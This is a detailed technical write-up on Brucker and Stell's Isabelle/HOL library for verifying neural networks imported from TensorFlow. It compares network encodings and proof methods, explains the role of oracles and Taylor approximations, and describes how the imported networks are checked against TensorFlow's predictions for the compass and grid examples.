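- **Activation layers** apply the same function, apart from the conversions between lists and vectors, which cancel out.
- **Dense layers** need a lemma that a vector times a matrix gives the same numbers as multiplying the vector with each column, entry by entry, and adding the products. The list version multiplies inputs by weights and the matrix version weights by inputs, so the proof uses the fact that the order of multiplication does not matter.

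Both encodings produce the same values after the first layer. Activation functions preserve length, so the number of values matches the next layer's input size. The induction hypothesis therefore applies to the remaining layers, with these values as input.

The prediction function for a single layer takes the whole network as an argument, which complicates the proof because the induction removes layers from that network. Brucker and Stell first prove that the function depends only on the network's activation table, so the list of layers can be arbitrary.

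The equivalence theorems relate a network to its own conversion. Importing the same file twice, once with each target, produces two separate definitions, and the theorems do not apply to the pair until the user proves that one is the conversion of the other. None of the library's examples includes such a proof or uses the theorems.

### What the library proves about graphs

Brucker and Stell write in the abstract of *Neural Networks*, the library's archive page, that they formalize feedforward networks in two ways and show that these are equivalent. The introduction to the library's document identifies the two ways as graphs and layers, and lists a proof of their semantic equivalence for networks that both can represent. However, the theories contain no such proof, and no theorem relates `predict_digraph_single` to either of the layer prediction functions.

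The library does define a notion of equivalence that could have served this purpose. According to *Theory NN_Digraph_Layers*, the source file that describes layers within graphs, two functions f and g on lists are equivalent if there are rearrangements p and p′ such that, for every list xs,

f(xs) = p′(f(p(xs)))

The function g does not appear in this equation. If both rearrangements leave the list as it is, the equation becomes f(xs) = f(xs), so any two functions are equivalent under this definition. For example, a function that returns its input is equivalent to one that replaces every number with 0. The second f was probably meant to be g. The lemma that follows the definition is correct but trivial, since its conclusion holds without its assumptions.

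The existing theorems about layers in graphs describe how vertices are connected. A set of edges counts as a dense layer if every source has an edge to every target, and as an activation layer if sources and targets match one to one. Brucker and Stell define functions that generate the edges for a dense, activation or output layer and prove that the edges have the right pattern.

These theorems do not cover the weights, and the function for dense layers handles them incorrectly. It takes a list with one weight for each new neuron, although a dense layer needs one for each edge. It generates an edge for every combination of weight, source and target. To add a layer of two neurons after two existing ones, with weights w₁ and w₂, it generates eight edges, two for each pair of vertices. The graph doesn't allow parallel edges, so only the first one added for each pair remains. The function that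 adds the edges starts at the end of the list, so all four remaining edges have weight w₂. All new neurons also receive the same bias. The dense-layer function therefore cannot build the example layer, and users should import their graphs or list the edges individually.

It is still plausible that graphs can express everything layers can, since any dense layer can be written as a set of weighted edges if its activation function works on single numbers. The importer does this when it creates a graph, but in ML code outside the logic. For the compass network, the graph and list versions both reproduce TensorFlow's predictions on four test inputs within a small tolerance, which is some evidence that they agree but not a proof for all inputs. A theorem about the graph version of a network should therefore not be cited as a theorem about the list version unless the user has proved that the two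 agree.

### Comparing proofs for the grid network

The library contains proofs of many of the same statements about the grid network in both layer encodings, so readers can compare them to check the recommendation to use lists for particular networks. Brucker and Stell also prove these statements for `predict_seq_layer_m'`, which uses matrices internally but takes and returns lists, so there are three versions of each proof to compare.

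In the table, `auto` is a proof method that combines the simplifier with logical reasoning, and `argo` is a prover for logical combinations of linear equations and inequalities.

| Statement | Lists | Matrices, vector output | Matrices, list output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form of the network | `auto` | `auto`, `normalization`, `simp_all` | `auto`, `normalization`, `simp` |
| Only three outputs are possible | `simp`, `auto` | `simp`, unfolding of vector definitions, `simp`, `auto` | `simp`, `auto` |
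| Each of four lemmas about input ranges | `simp` | `simp`, `normalization`, `argo` | `simp` |

The difference is clearest in the range lemmas, which state that the class stays the same while each pixel varies within an interval. The whole proof is `by(simp add: Let_def)` with lists, but the same call leaves something unproved with vectors, so the user has to add two more methods.

Part of the extra work with matrices comes from checking dimensions. To compute the closed form, Isabelle must prove at each layer that the number of rows matches the length of the incoming vector. The proof therefore names two additional lemmas, which give the numbers of rows and columns of a matrix built from a list of columns. With lists, the simplifier finds the lengths by counting the elements.

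The other cause is that vectors and matrices are abstract types, whose definitions hide how their values are built. A list is either empty or a first element followed by another list, so Isabelle can automatically split an equation such as `[a, b, c] = [0, 1, 0]` into three equations between numbers, which the simplifier can solve with the bounds on the pixels. Isabelle does not split `vec_of_list [a, b, c] = vec_of_list [0, 1, 0]` in this way. This is probably why the proofs need normalization, which evaluates both sides, and then `argo` for the remaining inequalities.

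The version with matrices inside and lists outside supports this explanation. Its closed form takes about as much work to prove as the one with vectors, but it is stated in terms of lists. Once Isabelle has it as a rewrite rule, the range lemmas again need only one call of the simplifier. The matrix arithmetic therefore adds work once per network, while vectors in the statement add more in many later lemmas.

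The final step of the range lemmas uses normalization with vectors and the simplifier with lists. Unlike the simplifier, normalization runs a program outside the kernel, so the longer vector proofs also require trusting more code in that step.

This comparison covers only one small network, and the same two people wrote all the proofs and may not have looked for the shortest ones. A few more rewrite rules for equations between vectors might remove much of the difference. The number of proof steps is also a poor guide to how long Isabelle takes to run them. Even so, the proofs are consistent with the advice to use lists for a particular network, and they show no advantage of matrices for this purpose.

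### When matrices are worth the effort

The main reason to use matrices is to prove general theorems. Mathematicians usually state results about neural networks in terms of vectors, matrices and distances, and Isabelle already has many lemmas about these. For example, the library's theory of Lipschitz continuity includes a theorem that applying the activation function softplus to every entry of two vectors never increases the distance between them.

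For this theory, however, Brucker and Stell had to put the dimensions back into the types. Isabelle has general theorems for normed vector spaces, where any two elements can be added and each has a norm. The type of all real matrices is not such a space, because a 9 × 3 matrix cannot sensibly be added to a 3 × 4 matrix. They therefore define new types, `fixed_vec` and `fixed_mat`, whose elements all have the same dimensions. A user who wants to apply these results to an imported network must first connect the two kinds of matrix.

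Some general theorems don't benefit from matrices. Brucker and Stell prove separately for each of the two layer encodings that a network returns a result exactly when its input has the right length, and the two proofs are almost the same.

Users can also combine the encodings. They can use the matrix encoding to prove a general theorem about networks, import their own network in the list encoding, and apply the theorem to that network through the equivalence theorems. This requires the theory `NN_Layers_Main`, which includes both layer encodings. Users who need only matrices can start from `NN_Layers_Matrix_Main`, and those who work with graphs can start from `NN_Digraph_Main`.

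If a proof about a particular network has to use matrices, the grid example suggests stating the theorem with `predict_seq_layer_m'` so that vectors do not appear in it. According to a comment in *Theory Grid_Layers_Matrix*, the source file for these proofs, importing the theory `Matrix_Impl` from `Jordan_Normal_Form` improves the performance of methods that rely on code generation, such as normalization.

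## Choosing how Isabelle computes the network's output

Isabelle stores an imported network as a definition and computes its output only when a proof or command requires it. To prove which class the network assigns to an input, the user chooses one of three kinds of proof method to compute the weighted sums: rewriting with the simplifier, normalization by evaluation, or running generated code. *Theory Evaluation*, a chapter of Isabelle's code-generation manual, compares them by the terms they can handle, their speed, and how much code the user has to trust.

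The layer with two inputs and two neurons from the comparison of encodings is small enough to follow through all three. Suppose that N is a network in the list encoding with an input layer, this dense layer and an output layer. For the input `[1, 1]` it returns −7.07 and 0.5, so it chooses class 1, counting from zero. In Isabelle, the statement is

```
Option.bind (predict_seq_layer_l N [1, 1]) pos_of_max = Some 1
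```

`Option.bind` passes the outputs to `pos_of_max` if there are any. To prove the statement, Isabelle has to calculate values such as the first neuron's sum, 1 × (−4.73) + 1 × (−4.61) + 2.27.

The methods mostly work with code equations, which are proved equations that can also serve as lines of a program. `foldl`, the function that goes through the layers, has two:

```
foldl f a [] = a
foldl f a (x # xs) = foldl f (f a x) xs
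```

Here `x # xs` is the list that starts with `x` and continues with `xs`. The equations form a recursive program when read from left to right. They are also theorems, so the program's result must equal the term it started from if the equations are applied correctly. The three methods differ in what applies the equations.

### Real numbers as exact fractions

Isabelle/HOL constructs the real numbers from infinite sequences of fractions. A program cannot work through an infinite sequence, so the code generator represents a real number as `Ratreal q`, where `q` is a fraction of two integers. Each basic operation has a proved code equation for this form, such as

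```
Ratreal p + Ratreal q = Ratreal (p + q)
```

To add a/c and b/d, the program calculates (ad + bc)/(cd) and cancels common factors. The first neuron's sum then takes two additions:

1. −473/100 + (−461/100) = −93,400/10,000 = −467/50
2. −467/50 + 227/100 = −35,350/5,000 = −707/100

The program, which never rounds, checks that −707/100 is less than the second neuron's 1/2 by cross-multiplying and comparing −707 × 2 = −1,414 with 1 × 100 = 100.

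Exact numbers get longer from layer to layer. The imported compass network's weights and biases have at most nine decimal places. If the pixels are all 0 or 1, the sums in the first dense layer also have at most nine. For the north-west image, the first hidden neuron's sum is exactly 0.826468387. The second dense layer multiplies such numbers by its own weights, so the outputs can have 18 places, and every further layer could add nine more.

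The activation function also affects the number of digits. The binary step returns 0 or 1, so the digits do not accumulate. Softsign, which divides v by |v| + 1, makes them accumulate because the results for different neurons usually have unrelated denominators. Adding the outputs of 16 such neurons can produce a denominator with well over 100 digits.

### Rewriting with the simplifier

The simplifier looks for a part of the statement that matches the left side of an equation and replaces it with the right side. It repeats this until no equation applies. To pair the inputs with the first neuron's weights, for example, it goes through these terms:

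```
zip [1, 1] [-4.73, -4.61]
(1, -4.73) # zip [1] [-4.61]
(1, -4.73) # (1, -4.61) # zip [] []
(1, -4.73) # (1, -4.61) # []
```

The simplifier then replaces the pairs with their products, the products with their sum, and so on, until the sum is −707/100 and the whole statement is `True`. The kernel justifies every replacement and links them into one theorem, so the user has to trust only the kernel, not the simplifier.

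This also makes the method slow. Each replacement produces a theorem, and even a single multiplication needs many replacements because Isabelle/HOL represents whole numbers in binary. A weight with nine decimal digits has up to 30 binary digits.

Users can call the simplifier in several ways. The ordinary method, `simp`, uses Isabelle's general collection of rules and any others the user names. The collection includes laws of algebra, so `simp` can rearrange expressions with unknowns. `code_simp` uses the code equations instead.

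Brucker and Stell combine `code_simp` and `simp` in a proof about a polynomial that the library uses in place of the exponential function. They show that the degree-2 version equals 1 + x + x²/2 for every real x. `code_simp` unfolds the definition, which adds up the terms in a loop, and `simp` finishes the proof. Since x is a variable in this lemma, rewriting can handle variables as well as particular numbers.

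The library provides its own proof method, `predict_layer`, which calls the simplifier with only the rules in a set named `nn_layer` and any that the user supplies. The basic set covers `foldl`, the length of a list, conditional expressions, optional results and local definitions. Importing a network in a layer encoding adds more rules to the set. This restriction to selected rules lets `predict_layer` expand the layers without rearranging the rest of the goal.

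The basic set has no rules for adding or multiplying numbers, so a user who wants a numerical answer will usually have to call `simp` afterwards. Brucker and Stell use `predict_layer` in the general proof that lists and matrices give the same predictions, where the weights are unknown and there is nothing to calculate. Their compass and grid examples do not use it.

When rewriting fails, the simplifier usually leaves a partly simplified goal, which often helps the user see which function it could not unfold and add the missing rule. A large calculation may instead run for so long that the user gives up.

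### Normalization by evaluation

Normalization by evaluation, which users call with the method `normalization`, replaces the many small kernel steps with one run of a program. Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, in *Tools/nbe.ML*, implemented it as follows:

1. Isabelle collects the code equations that the term depends on and writes an ML function for each constant. Every such function ends with a catch-all clause. If none of the equations fits the arguments, this clause returns the unevaluated call as a piece of data.
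2. The ML compiler translates the functions, and Isabelle runs them on the term.
3. Isabelle turns the resulting ML value back into a term of the logic. If the value is a closure, meaning an ML function that is still waiting for arguments, Isabelle applies it to a placeholder and reads back what it returns.
4. The ML values contain no types of the logic, so Isabelle infers the types of the new term.
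5. An oracle returns the theorem that the original term equals the new one.

In the example, the program computes −707/100 and 1/2, finds the position of the larger number, and compares that position with 1. Isabelle reads back `True`, which proves the statement. If the user had claimed class 0, Isabelle would have read back `False`, showing that the claim was wrong.

The catch-all clause is what makes the method useful for inputs that are not known. Suppose that the input is `[x, 1]`, where `x` is a free variable. Isabelle first turns the term into a function of `x`, normalizes this function, and applies the result to `x` again. When the program reaches the product of `x` and −4.73, it finds a placeholder where the code equation for multiplication expects a fraction. The catch-all clause then returns the product as it stands, and the first neuron's sum becomes

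(x × (−4.73) + (−4.61)) + 2.27

A person would simplify this to −4.73x − 2.34, but normalization does not, because the expression in brackets contains `x` and no code equation regroups a sum. Proofs with variables therefore often need another method after normalization, such as `argo` in the grid network's matrix proofs.

Variables can also cause the program to run forever. Andreas Lochbihler reported a contrived function whose code equation distinguishes between zero and a successor and calls the function again in both cases. Normalization did not terminate when the argument was an unknown number `n`, although one would expect Isabelle to return the call unevaluated. Layer networks are less likely to have this problem because their recursion follows the list of layers, which is known even when the input is not.

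*A Compiled Implementation of Normalization by Evaluation* (Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow, 2008) describes the technique and presents an Isabelle verification of a detailed formal model of the implementation. This is a good reason to believe that the approach is sound. However, the proof is about the model, and a programming error in the ML file, *Tools/nbe.ML*, could still lead to a false theorem. The file has also changed since 2008. Its July 2025 revision (Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, 2025) still builds on the code generator and provides `dynamic_conv`, which Brucker and Stell's library calls.

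### Running generated code

The method `eval` also compiles the code equations to ML, but it does not try to turn the answer back into a term. Haftmann (2015), in *Tools/Code/code_runtime.ML*, implemented it in these steps:

1. Isabelle rejects the statement if it contains free variables.
2. The code generator translates the statement and everything it depends on into an ML program.
3. Isabelle compiles and runs the program. Its result type has only one value, `Holds`.
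4. If the program returns `Holds`, an oracle named `holds_by_evaluation` returns a theorem that equates the statement with a trivially true one. This proves the statement.
5. If the program stops because no equation fits, the oracle only returns the theorem that the statement equals itself, and the proof fails.

The neuron's sum is again −707/100, but this number exists only while the program is running and never becomes a term in the logic. According to Isabelle's manual, the translation from ML values back to terms is not treated as trustworthy because users can configure it so freely. Isabelle doesn't need this translation when the program only confirms a statement or fails to confirm it.

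The user therefore has to know the answer before calling `eval`, which fails on a false statement without showing the right answer. The command `value` evaluates a term and prints the result without proving anything. It tries generated code first and normalization second. For the example, a user could enter the left side of the statement after `value`, see `Some 1`, write this on the right side, and prove the equation with `eval`.

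Although a statement cannot contain free variables, it may still contain "for every x in this list". For instance, a user could have Isabelle generate the list of all 512 images with nine black or white pixels and prove that the compass network returns a result for each, using a single call instead of 512 separate proofs.

Generated code is fast because it is an ordinary compiled program. It doesn't record unevaluated calls, and it can use ML's own whole numbers in place of binary digits in the logic. Brucker and Stell write in their manual that `eval` is much faster than the alternatives in many scenarios, but that its safety depends on how the code generator is configured.

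### Which results come from oracles

Rewriting uses no oracle, while `normalization` and `eval` each use one. *Writing an Oracle (TBD)*, a chapter of a programming tutorial, explains that theorems proved with an oracle carry a mark that warns users of possible errors.

Some of the software behind the oracles is needed in any case. Isabelle's kernel is itself an ML program, so even a theorem proved by rewriting relies on the ML compiler and runtime. The oracles add the translation from the logic to ML, and for this they need different things to be correct:

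- `normalization` relies on the code that writes the ML functions, reads the result back and infers its types. It builds these functions directly from the code equations.
- `eval` relies on the full code generator, including any settings that replace an Isabelle type or function with one from ML. It does not need the code that reads terms back.

A setting that maps an Isabelle function to an ML function with different behaviour could make `eval` prove something false, but would not affect `normalization`. `eval` uses whatever settings are in force when the user calls it, including those from imported theories. An error in reading terms back would affect only `normalization`. *Theory Evaluation* calls the amount of trusted code for `normalization` considerable and warns in particular about users' own settings for generated code. `eval` is arguably the riskier of the two, mainly because anyone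 can change its settings, whereas few people change the source of `normalization`.

For a small network, the user can find a statement that `eval` proves, replace the method with `code_simp`, and see whether the proof finishes in an acceptable time. If it does, the theorem stays the same but no longer depends on an oracle for that step.

### Why the exponential function is a problem

Exact fractions are enough for the identity, the binary step, the sign function, softsign, ReLU and the hard sigmoid. These functions only add, multiply, divide and compare. The sigmoid is different. It is defined as

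sigmoid(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

If v is a nonzero rational number, e⁻ᵛ and the sigmoid of v are both irrational, so no value of the form `Ratreal q` can represent them. Isabelle defines the exponential function as the infinite series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … and provides no program that can finish summing it. `eval` therefore fails, and `normalization` at best returns an expression that still contains an unevaluated series.

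Softmax has the same problem because it divides the exponential of each of a layer's sums by the total of those exponentials, giving positive shares that add up to 1. Swish, tanh, GELU, softplus and the exponential activation function are also affected. ELU and SELU use the exponential function only when their argument is zero or less, so normalization should still give an exact result for a positive sum.

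Users who only need the class can skip softmax if it appears only in the last layer, and compare the sums that go into it instead. The largest sum gives the largest output, because the exponential function always increases and softmax divides all the exponentials by the same positive number. In the example the sums are −7.07 and 0.5, so the network would still choose class 1. The user has to prove once that softmax preserves the order, and can then use exact fractions for every input. This does not help with a sigmoid in a hidden layer, because the next layer needs its actual values.

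### Taylor polynomials define a different network

The library's first solution is a Taylor approximation of the exponential function, in which `exptaylor n x` adds the terms from x⁰/0! to xⁿ/n!. Brucker and Stell use it to define executable versions of the sigmoid, softmax, swish, ELU, SELU and several other functions, each with the degree n as an extra argument.

How well these versions work depends on the degree and on the argument. For the NOR neuron's sum of 2.27, where the sigmoid is about 0.906, the replacement gives:

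| Degree | Replacement for sigmoid(2.27) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.434 |
| 3 | 2.802 |
| 4 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 1.041 |
| 6 | 0.869 |
| 8 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.906 |

With degrees 3 and 5, the polynomial is negative at −2.27, so the denominator falls below 1 and the result is greater than 1, which is impossible for a sigmoid. A proof that relies on the output lying between 0 and 1 would not apply to the replacement.

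For softmax, the effect can be worse. Suppose that the example layer used softmax and had the sums −7.07 and 0.5. The true shares are about 0.0005 and 0.9995. With degree 2, the polynomial is

- 1 − 7.07 + 7.07²/2 ≈ 18.92 for the first neuron
- 1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 = 1.625 for the second neuron

The shares become about 0.92 and 0.08, so the network wrongly chooses class 0. This happens because the term x²/2 is large and positive when x is strongly negative, while the exponential function is almost zero there. Odd degrees can produce the same error. With degree 3, the first polynomial is about −39.98, the total is negative, and the shares are about 1.04 and −0.04. For these two sums, the replacement first gives the right class at degree 15.

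If a replacement function changed the network's predicted class, Isabelle would still prove the wrong class. To transfer a result to the original network, the user needs a bound on the difference between the original function and its replacement for all the sums that can occur. The theory that defines the replacements has no such bound, but Taylor's theorem provides one. The user still has to work out how large the sums can become and follow the error through the remaining layers. The replacement is easiest to justify when the sums are small or the degree is high, though a high degree makes the fractions longer.

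### Proving bounds on the original function

The library's other option is the method `approximation`, which comes with Isabelle and keeps the original function. It proves inequalities between expressions that may contain exponentials, logarithms, square roots and similar functions. For each part of an expression, it computes lower and upper bounds guaranteed to enclose the exact value. If the bounds for the two sides do not overlap and are in the right order, the inequality follows.

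Suppose the user wants to prove sigmoid(2.27) > 0.9. The method could establish that e⁻²·²⁷ lies between 0.1033 and 0.1034. The sigmoid then lies between 1/1.1034 and 1/1.1033, or about 0.9063 and 0.9064, which proves the claim. The theorem is about the function in the TensorFlow model and needs no separate argument about the error.

`approximation` takes a number that sets how many binary digits it keeps. More digits give tighter bounds but take longer. Brucker and Stell's method `forced_approximation` tries 15, 30, 60 and 120 in turn and stops at the first that works. They intend it mainly for debugging and experiments. Once it has succeeded, the user can replace it with a direct call to `approximation` at the precision that worked, so that Isabelle doesn't repeat the failed attempts when it checks the theory again.

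The method has three limits. It handles arithmetic but not networks, so the user first has to unfold the layers with the simplifier until only an inequality between numbers remains. It cannot prove an inequality when the two sides are equal and the bounds always overlap. It runs generated code for speed, so the resulting theorem also depends on an oracle. The bounds are mathematically rigorous, but the kernel does not recheck the arithmetic that produced them.

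### The five proof modes

Isabelle also has to compute things during the import, for example to prove that each list of weights has the right length. The user cannot name a proof method for these proofs, because the command `import_TensorFlow` generates them. The setting `nn_proof_mode` selects one instead:

| Mode | Proofs during the import | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `skip` | None | The definitions exist, but the theorem that the network is well formed does not |
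| `sorry` | Isabelle accepts the statements without proof | The theorems exist, but nothing supports them |
| `eval` | Generated code, where possible | Usually the fastest mode with real proofs |
| `nbe` | Normalization by evaluation, where possible | The default |
| `safe` | Rewriting with code equations | No oracle from these calculations |

The `safe` mode has the simplifier apply the code equations, as `code_simp` does, and never runs them as an ML program. The manual describes this less exactly as avoiding the code generator.

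`skip` and `sorry` are for work in progress. After an import with `skip`, a user can still prove individual classifications with `eval`, since these proofs only need the definitions, but can't use the locale's theorems. `sorry` makes those theorems available, so the user can develop all later proofs without waiting for the import and then switch to a mode that proves the assumptions. Until then, a false assumption could go unnoticed. For example, if the import produced a layer with a missing weight, every theorem of the locale would still appear to apply to it.

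The default mode is `nbe`, but in their compass and grid examples Brucker and Stell switch to `eval` just before each `import_TensorFlow` command and back to `nbe` just after it. They give no reason, but they probably use `eval` because it is faster.

Switching back restores the default for later imports but does not affect theorems the import has already proved or methods the user names in later proofs. The four classification theorems for the compass network still use `eval`, while the list version's comparison with TensorFlow uses `normalization`.

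The mode chosen for the import can affect later theorems, even those whose own proofs don't use `eval`. Brucker and Stell prove with `simp` that the compass network returns a result exactly when the input has nine entries. The simplifier goes through the kernel, but the proof uses the theorem that the network is well formed, which the import proved with `eval`, so the new theorem also depends on the oracle. To avoid this, a user has to select `safe` before the import and then rerun the later proofs.

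### Matching the method to the goal

A practical order is to compute the answer with `value`, prove it with `eval`, and try `code_simp` once the statement is final. Goals with unknown inputs need `simp` or `normalization` from the start. The table assumes that the user already trusts the kernel and the ML system that runs it.

| Method | What else the user trusts | Suitable goals | Typical failure |
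|---|---|---|---|
| `simp`, `code_simp`, `predict_layer` | Nothing | Small networks, unknown inputs, final versions of important theorems | Takes too long, or stops at a function for which it has no rule |
| `normalization` | The translation to ML and back, through an oracle | Larger calculations, including some with unknown inputs | Leaves an expression that needs algebra, or occasionally does not terminate |
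| `eval` | The code generator and all its current settings, through an oracle | Particular inputs, or finite lists of them, when the expected answer is known | Rejects free variables, cannot evaluate the exponential function, and gives no correct answer when the claim is false |
| `approximation` | The generated code that computes the bounds, through an oracle | Inequalities with the exponential function, after the user has unfolded the network | The two sides are equal or too close for the chosen precision |

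## Checking that the imported network reproduces TensorFlow's predictions

A theorem about the imported network is informative about the trained one only if the two compute nearly the same outputs. The importer is unverified, so Brucker and Stell test its result by giving both networks the same inputs and proving in Isabelle that the outputs agree.

Once the user has loaded the test inputs and TensorFlow's predictions, the imported network's agreement with those predictions is an ordinary theorem about the imported function and two tables of numbers. TensorFlow does not appear in the theorem, so the user has to make sure that the predictions come from the exported model.

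This test can catch errors that the well-formedness proof misses, such as a bias that the importer has confused with a weight.

### Three ways to compare outputs

The library writes a ≈[ε]≈ b for |a − b| ≤ ε, which means that a and b differ by at most ε. It has three checks for a whole file of test data:

| Check | Name in the library | Condition for each test input |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | `ensure_testdata_range_list` | Every output is within ε of the expected number |
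| Interval | `ensure_testdata_interval_list` | Every output lies in the interval given for it |
| Maximum | `ensure_testdata_max_list` | The largest output has the same position in both lists |

All three fail if the network returns no result for one of the inputs.

Users can generate the intervals with `intervals_of_l`, which replaces each prediction y with the interval from y − |δ| to y + |δ|. The interval check is then equivalent to the tolerance check with ε = |δ|. The interval check also allows intervals of different widths, which is useful, for example, when some outputs are much larger than others and have larger rounding errors.

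The maximum check tests only whether the largest output belongs to the same class in TensorFlow and Isabelle. If TensorFlow returns 0.9 and 0.1 and Isabelle returns 3 and 2, the check succeeds because class 0 has the larger output in both. Brucker and Stell describe it as a weaker test for networks that use the largest output as their answer. It is also useful when the Isabelle version leaves out a final softmax.

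The checks pair inputs with predictions and stop at the end of the shorter list. If the predictions file has only three rows, the checks ignore every input after the third, and if the file is empty, they succeed for any network. The tolerance and interval checks also ignore any output whose number is missing from a row. Users should therefore prove separately that the inputs and predictions have the same number of rows and that each row of predictions has one number per output.

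### The compass network by hand

The compass network's 46 parameters are 9 × 3 weights and 3 biases in the hidden layer, and 3 × 4 weights and 4 biases in the output layer. Every activation function is the identity.

The nine pixels form a 3 × 3 square, numbered from 0 to 8 row by row. In all four images that the classification theorems use, the corners and the centre are 1. The images differ only in the pixels in the middle of each side. The north-west image has 1 at the top and on the left, and 0 on the right and at the bottom:

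```
1 1 1
1 1 0
1 0 1
```

For this image, the first hidden neuron adds its bias and the weights of the seven pixels that are 1:

0.007082077 + 0.6684626 − 1.2952799 − 0.2857958 + 1.7300206 + 0.63918763 − 0.45270395 − 0.18450487 = 0.826468387

The other two hidden neurons return about 1.177040 and 1.670820. The first output is therefore

0.47920802 + 0.041088365 × 0.826468 + 0.14860405 × 1.177040 + 0.2445593 × 1.670820 ≈ 1.097

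The same calculation for the other outputs and images gives these results, rounded to three decimal places:

| Image | Middle pixels that are 1 | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | top, left | **1.097** | −1.374 | −1.692 | −0.879 |
| North-east | top, right | 1.133 | **5.885** | 1.682 | −8.219 |
| South-east | bottom, right | 0.843 | −1.489 | **3.479** | −2.215 |
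| South-west | bottom, left | 0.806 | −8.749 | 0.105 | **5.125** |

The largest outputs are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, as in the four classification theorems. Those theorems do not involve TensorFlow, so they cannot replace the comparison with its predictions.

### The agreement theorems

Brucker and Stell prove agreement for the compass network in all three encodings:

| Encoding | What the theorem compares | Tolerance | Method |
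|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | The first output for four inputs | 0.0001 | `normalization` |
| Graph | All outputs for four inputs | 0.0001 | `normalization` |
| List | All outputs for four inputs | 0.001 | `normalization` |
| List | All outputs for the whole test file | 0.000001 | `eval` |
| Matrix | All outputs for four inputs | 0.001 | `eval` |
| Matrix | All outputs for the whole test file | 0.000001 | `eval` |

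The four inputs are the first four rows of the test file. They are probably the same as the four compass images, which are in a separate file, but no lemma states this.

All three encodings calculate exactly, and Brucker and Stell chose the tolerances themselves, so a smaller tolerance does not mean that an encoding is more accurate. For lists and matrices, the theorem with 0.000001 implies the one with 0.001. The graph version should also pass with 0.000001, although the library contains no such theorem.

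A smaller tolerance lets the test detect smaller errors in the import. Suppose the import changed the weight 0.041088365 to 0.041288365, an error of 0.0002. This weight multiplies the first hidden neuron's value, which is between about −2.3 and 3.5 for the four compass images, so the first output would change by at most 0.0007. A test on these images with a tolerance of 0.001 could miss the error, but one with a tolerance of 0.000001 would detect it.

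Before the lemmas, the graph example also has four `value` commands that check whether first outputs agree to within 0.15, a tolerance too loose to be useful. All four use the output for the first test input, but each compares it with the prediction for a different input, probably because of a copying mistake. If the test inputs are the compass images in the order of the table, the second command compares 1.097 for north-west with 1.133 for north-east, and the check passes. The mistake does not affect the theorems, which pair each input with its own prediction.

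### The grid and digits networks

For the grid network, Brucker and Stell use the interval check with δ = 0.000001 and prove it with the simplifier. They also use the maximum check, but with a file of expectations (the answers the network is supposed to give) instead of predictions, so this lemma tests whether the network is right on a small set of images. A third lemma shows that the largest output always exceeds the second largest by at least 1.

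The library's document cites all three lemmas as showing that the Isabelle network computes the same predictions as TensorFlow, but only the interval check compares the two directly. The difference matters because a correct import has to misclassify any image that TensorFlow misclassifies.

The library's examples do not include the dot-matrix digits network from the 2023 conference paper. Brucker and Stell published the paper's formalisation and case studies on the research-data repository Zenodo, and readers who want to rerun the digits example can start there. The compass and grid results provide no evidence about the digits network, whose weights need a separate comparison.

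### Why the outputs are not exactly equal

TensorFlow's 32-bit floats have 24 significant binary digits, so TensorFlow rounds the result of almost every multiplication and addition, while Isabelle calculates exactly. Each rounding changes a number by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 0.000006%, but the errors can accumulate. The importer also converts the weights to decimals, which adds a much smaller difference.

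Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. For example, the next float after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice gives 16,777,216, because each sum rounds back to it, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Different processors may add a neuron's products in different orders, so the same TensorFlow model can give slightly different predictions on two machines, and the predictions file records only one run.

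Requiring exact equality or setting too small a tolerance would reject correct imports. One of the outputs for the south-west image is about −8.749. Floats of this size are about 0.00000095 apart, so even the closest float can differ from the exact output by almost 0.0000005. A tolerance of 0.0000001 could therefore reject a perfect import, whereas the library's 0.000001 leaves a little room for earlier rounding errors.

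### When the two versions can choose different classes

Agreement within a tolerance does not always mean that both versions choose the same class. Suppose that a network with two classes gives these outputs (the numbers are invented):

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 0.5004 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| Isabelle | 0.4998 | 0.5003 | 1 |

The imported network's two outputs differ from TensorFlow's by 0.0006 and 0.0003, so they pass the check with a tolerance of 0.001. The two networks still predict different classes, because TensorFlow's two outputs are only 0.0004 apart.

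The predicted classes are guaranteed to agree if the largest output exceeds every other by more than 2ε. In the worst case, the largest output falls by ε and another rises by ε, so the gap shrinks by 2ε and the largest output stays ahead. With ε = 0.001, the gap must exceed 0.002.

The compass images are far from this limit. The smallest gap, for north-west, is about 1.98 (1.097 versus −0.879). If the test inputs are these images, even the weaker theorems guarantee that TensorFlow chooses the same classes. For other networks, users can combine the tolerance check with a proof that the gap is large enough, or add the maximum check for the inputs they have tested.

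### What agreement on four inputs leaves open

The four compass images test only part of the network. Their corner pixels are all 1, so swapping the weights for the top left and top right corners would not change any of the 16 outputs, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake however small the tolerance. For an image in which only the top left pixel is 1, the swap would make the first hidden neuron return about −0.279 instead of 0.676.

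The fourth image adds little to the other three. Because all activation functions are the identity, each output of the compass network is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each pixel. Mathematicians call such a function affine. Pixel by pixel, the south-west image equals north-west plus south-east minus north-east, and the outputs follow the same rule. For the first output,

1.097 + 0.843 − 1.133 ≈ 0.806

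with a small discrepancy in the last digit because the table is rounded. If two affine networks agree exactly on three of the images, they must agree on the fourth. Each output depends on ten numbers, a constant and nine multiples, and the four images give only three independent conditions on them.

For this network, ten better-chosen test images would be enough to bound the difference on every image with pixels between 0 and 1. One image has every pixel set to 0, and each of the other nine has a single pixel set to 1. If two affine functions agree within ε on these ten images, they differ by at most 17ε on every image in that range. The worst case is the image with nine 1s. Its output is the sum of the outputs for the nine single-pixel images minus eight times the output for the blank one, so the difference is at most 9ε + 8ε.

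This argument treats both networks as exact, so TensorFlow's rounding needs a separate bound. A standard estimate from numerical analysis bounds the rounding error in a sum by multiplying the number of roundings that can affect each term by 2⁻²⁴ and by the sum of the terms' absolute values. In the first hidden neuron, at most ten roundings affect each term, and the absolute values of its bias and weights add up to about 8.02. For pixels between 0 and 1, the rounding error is therefore below 0.000005, regardless of the order in which TensorFlow adds the products. A user could follow this error through the output layer to get a bound for every image. The library contains no proof of such a bound, since its only information about TensorFlow's arithmetic is the table of predictions.

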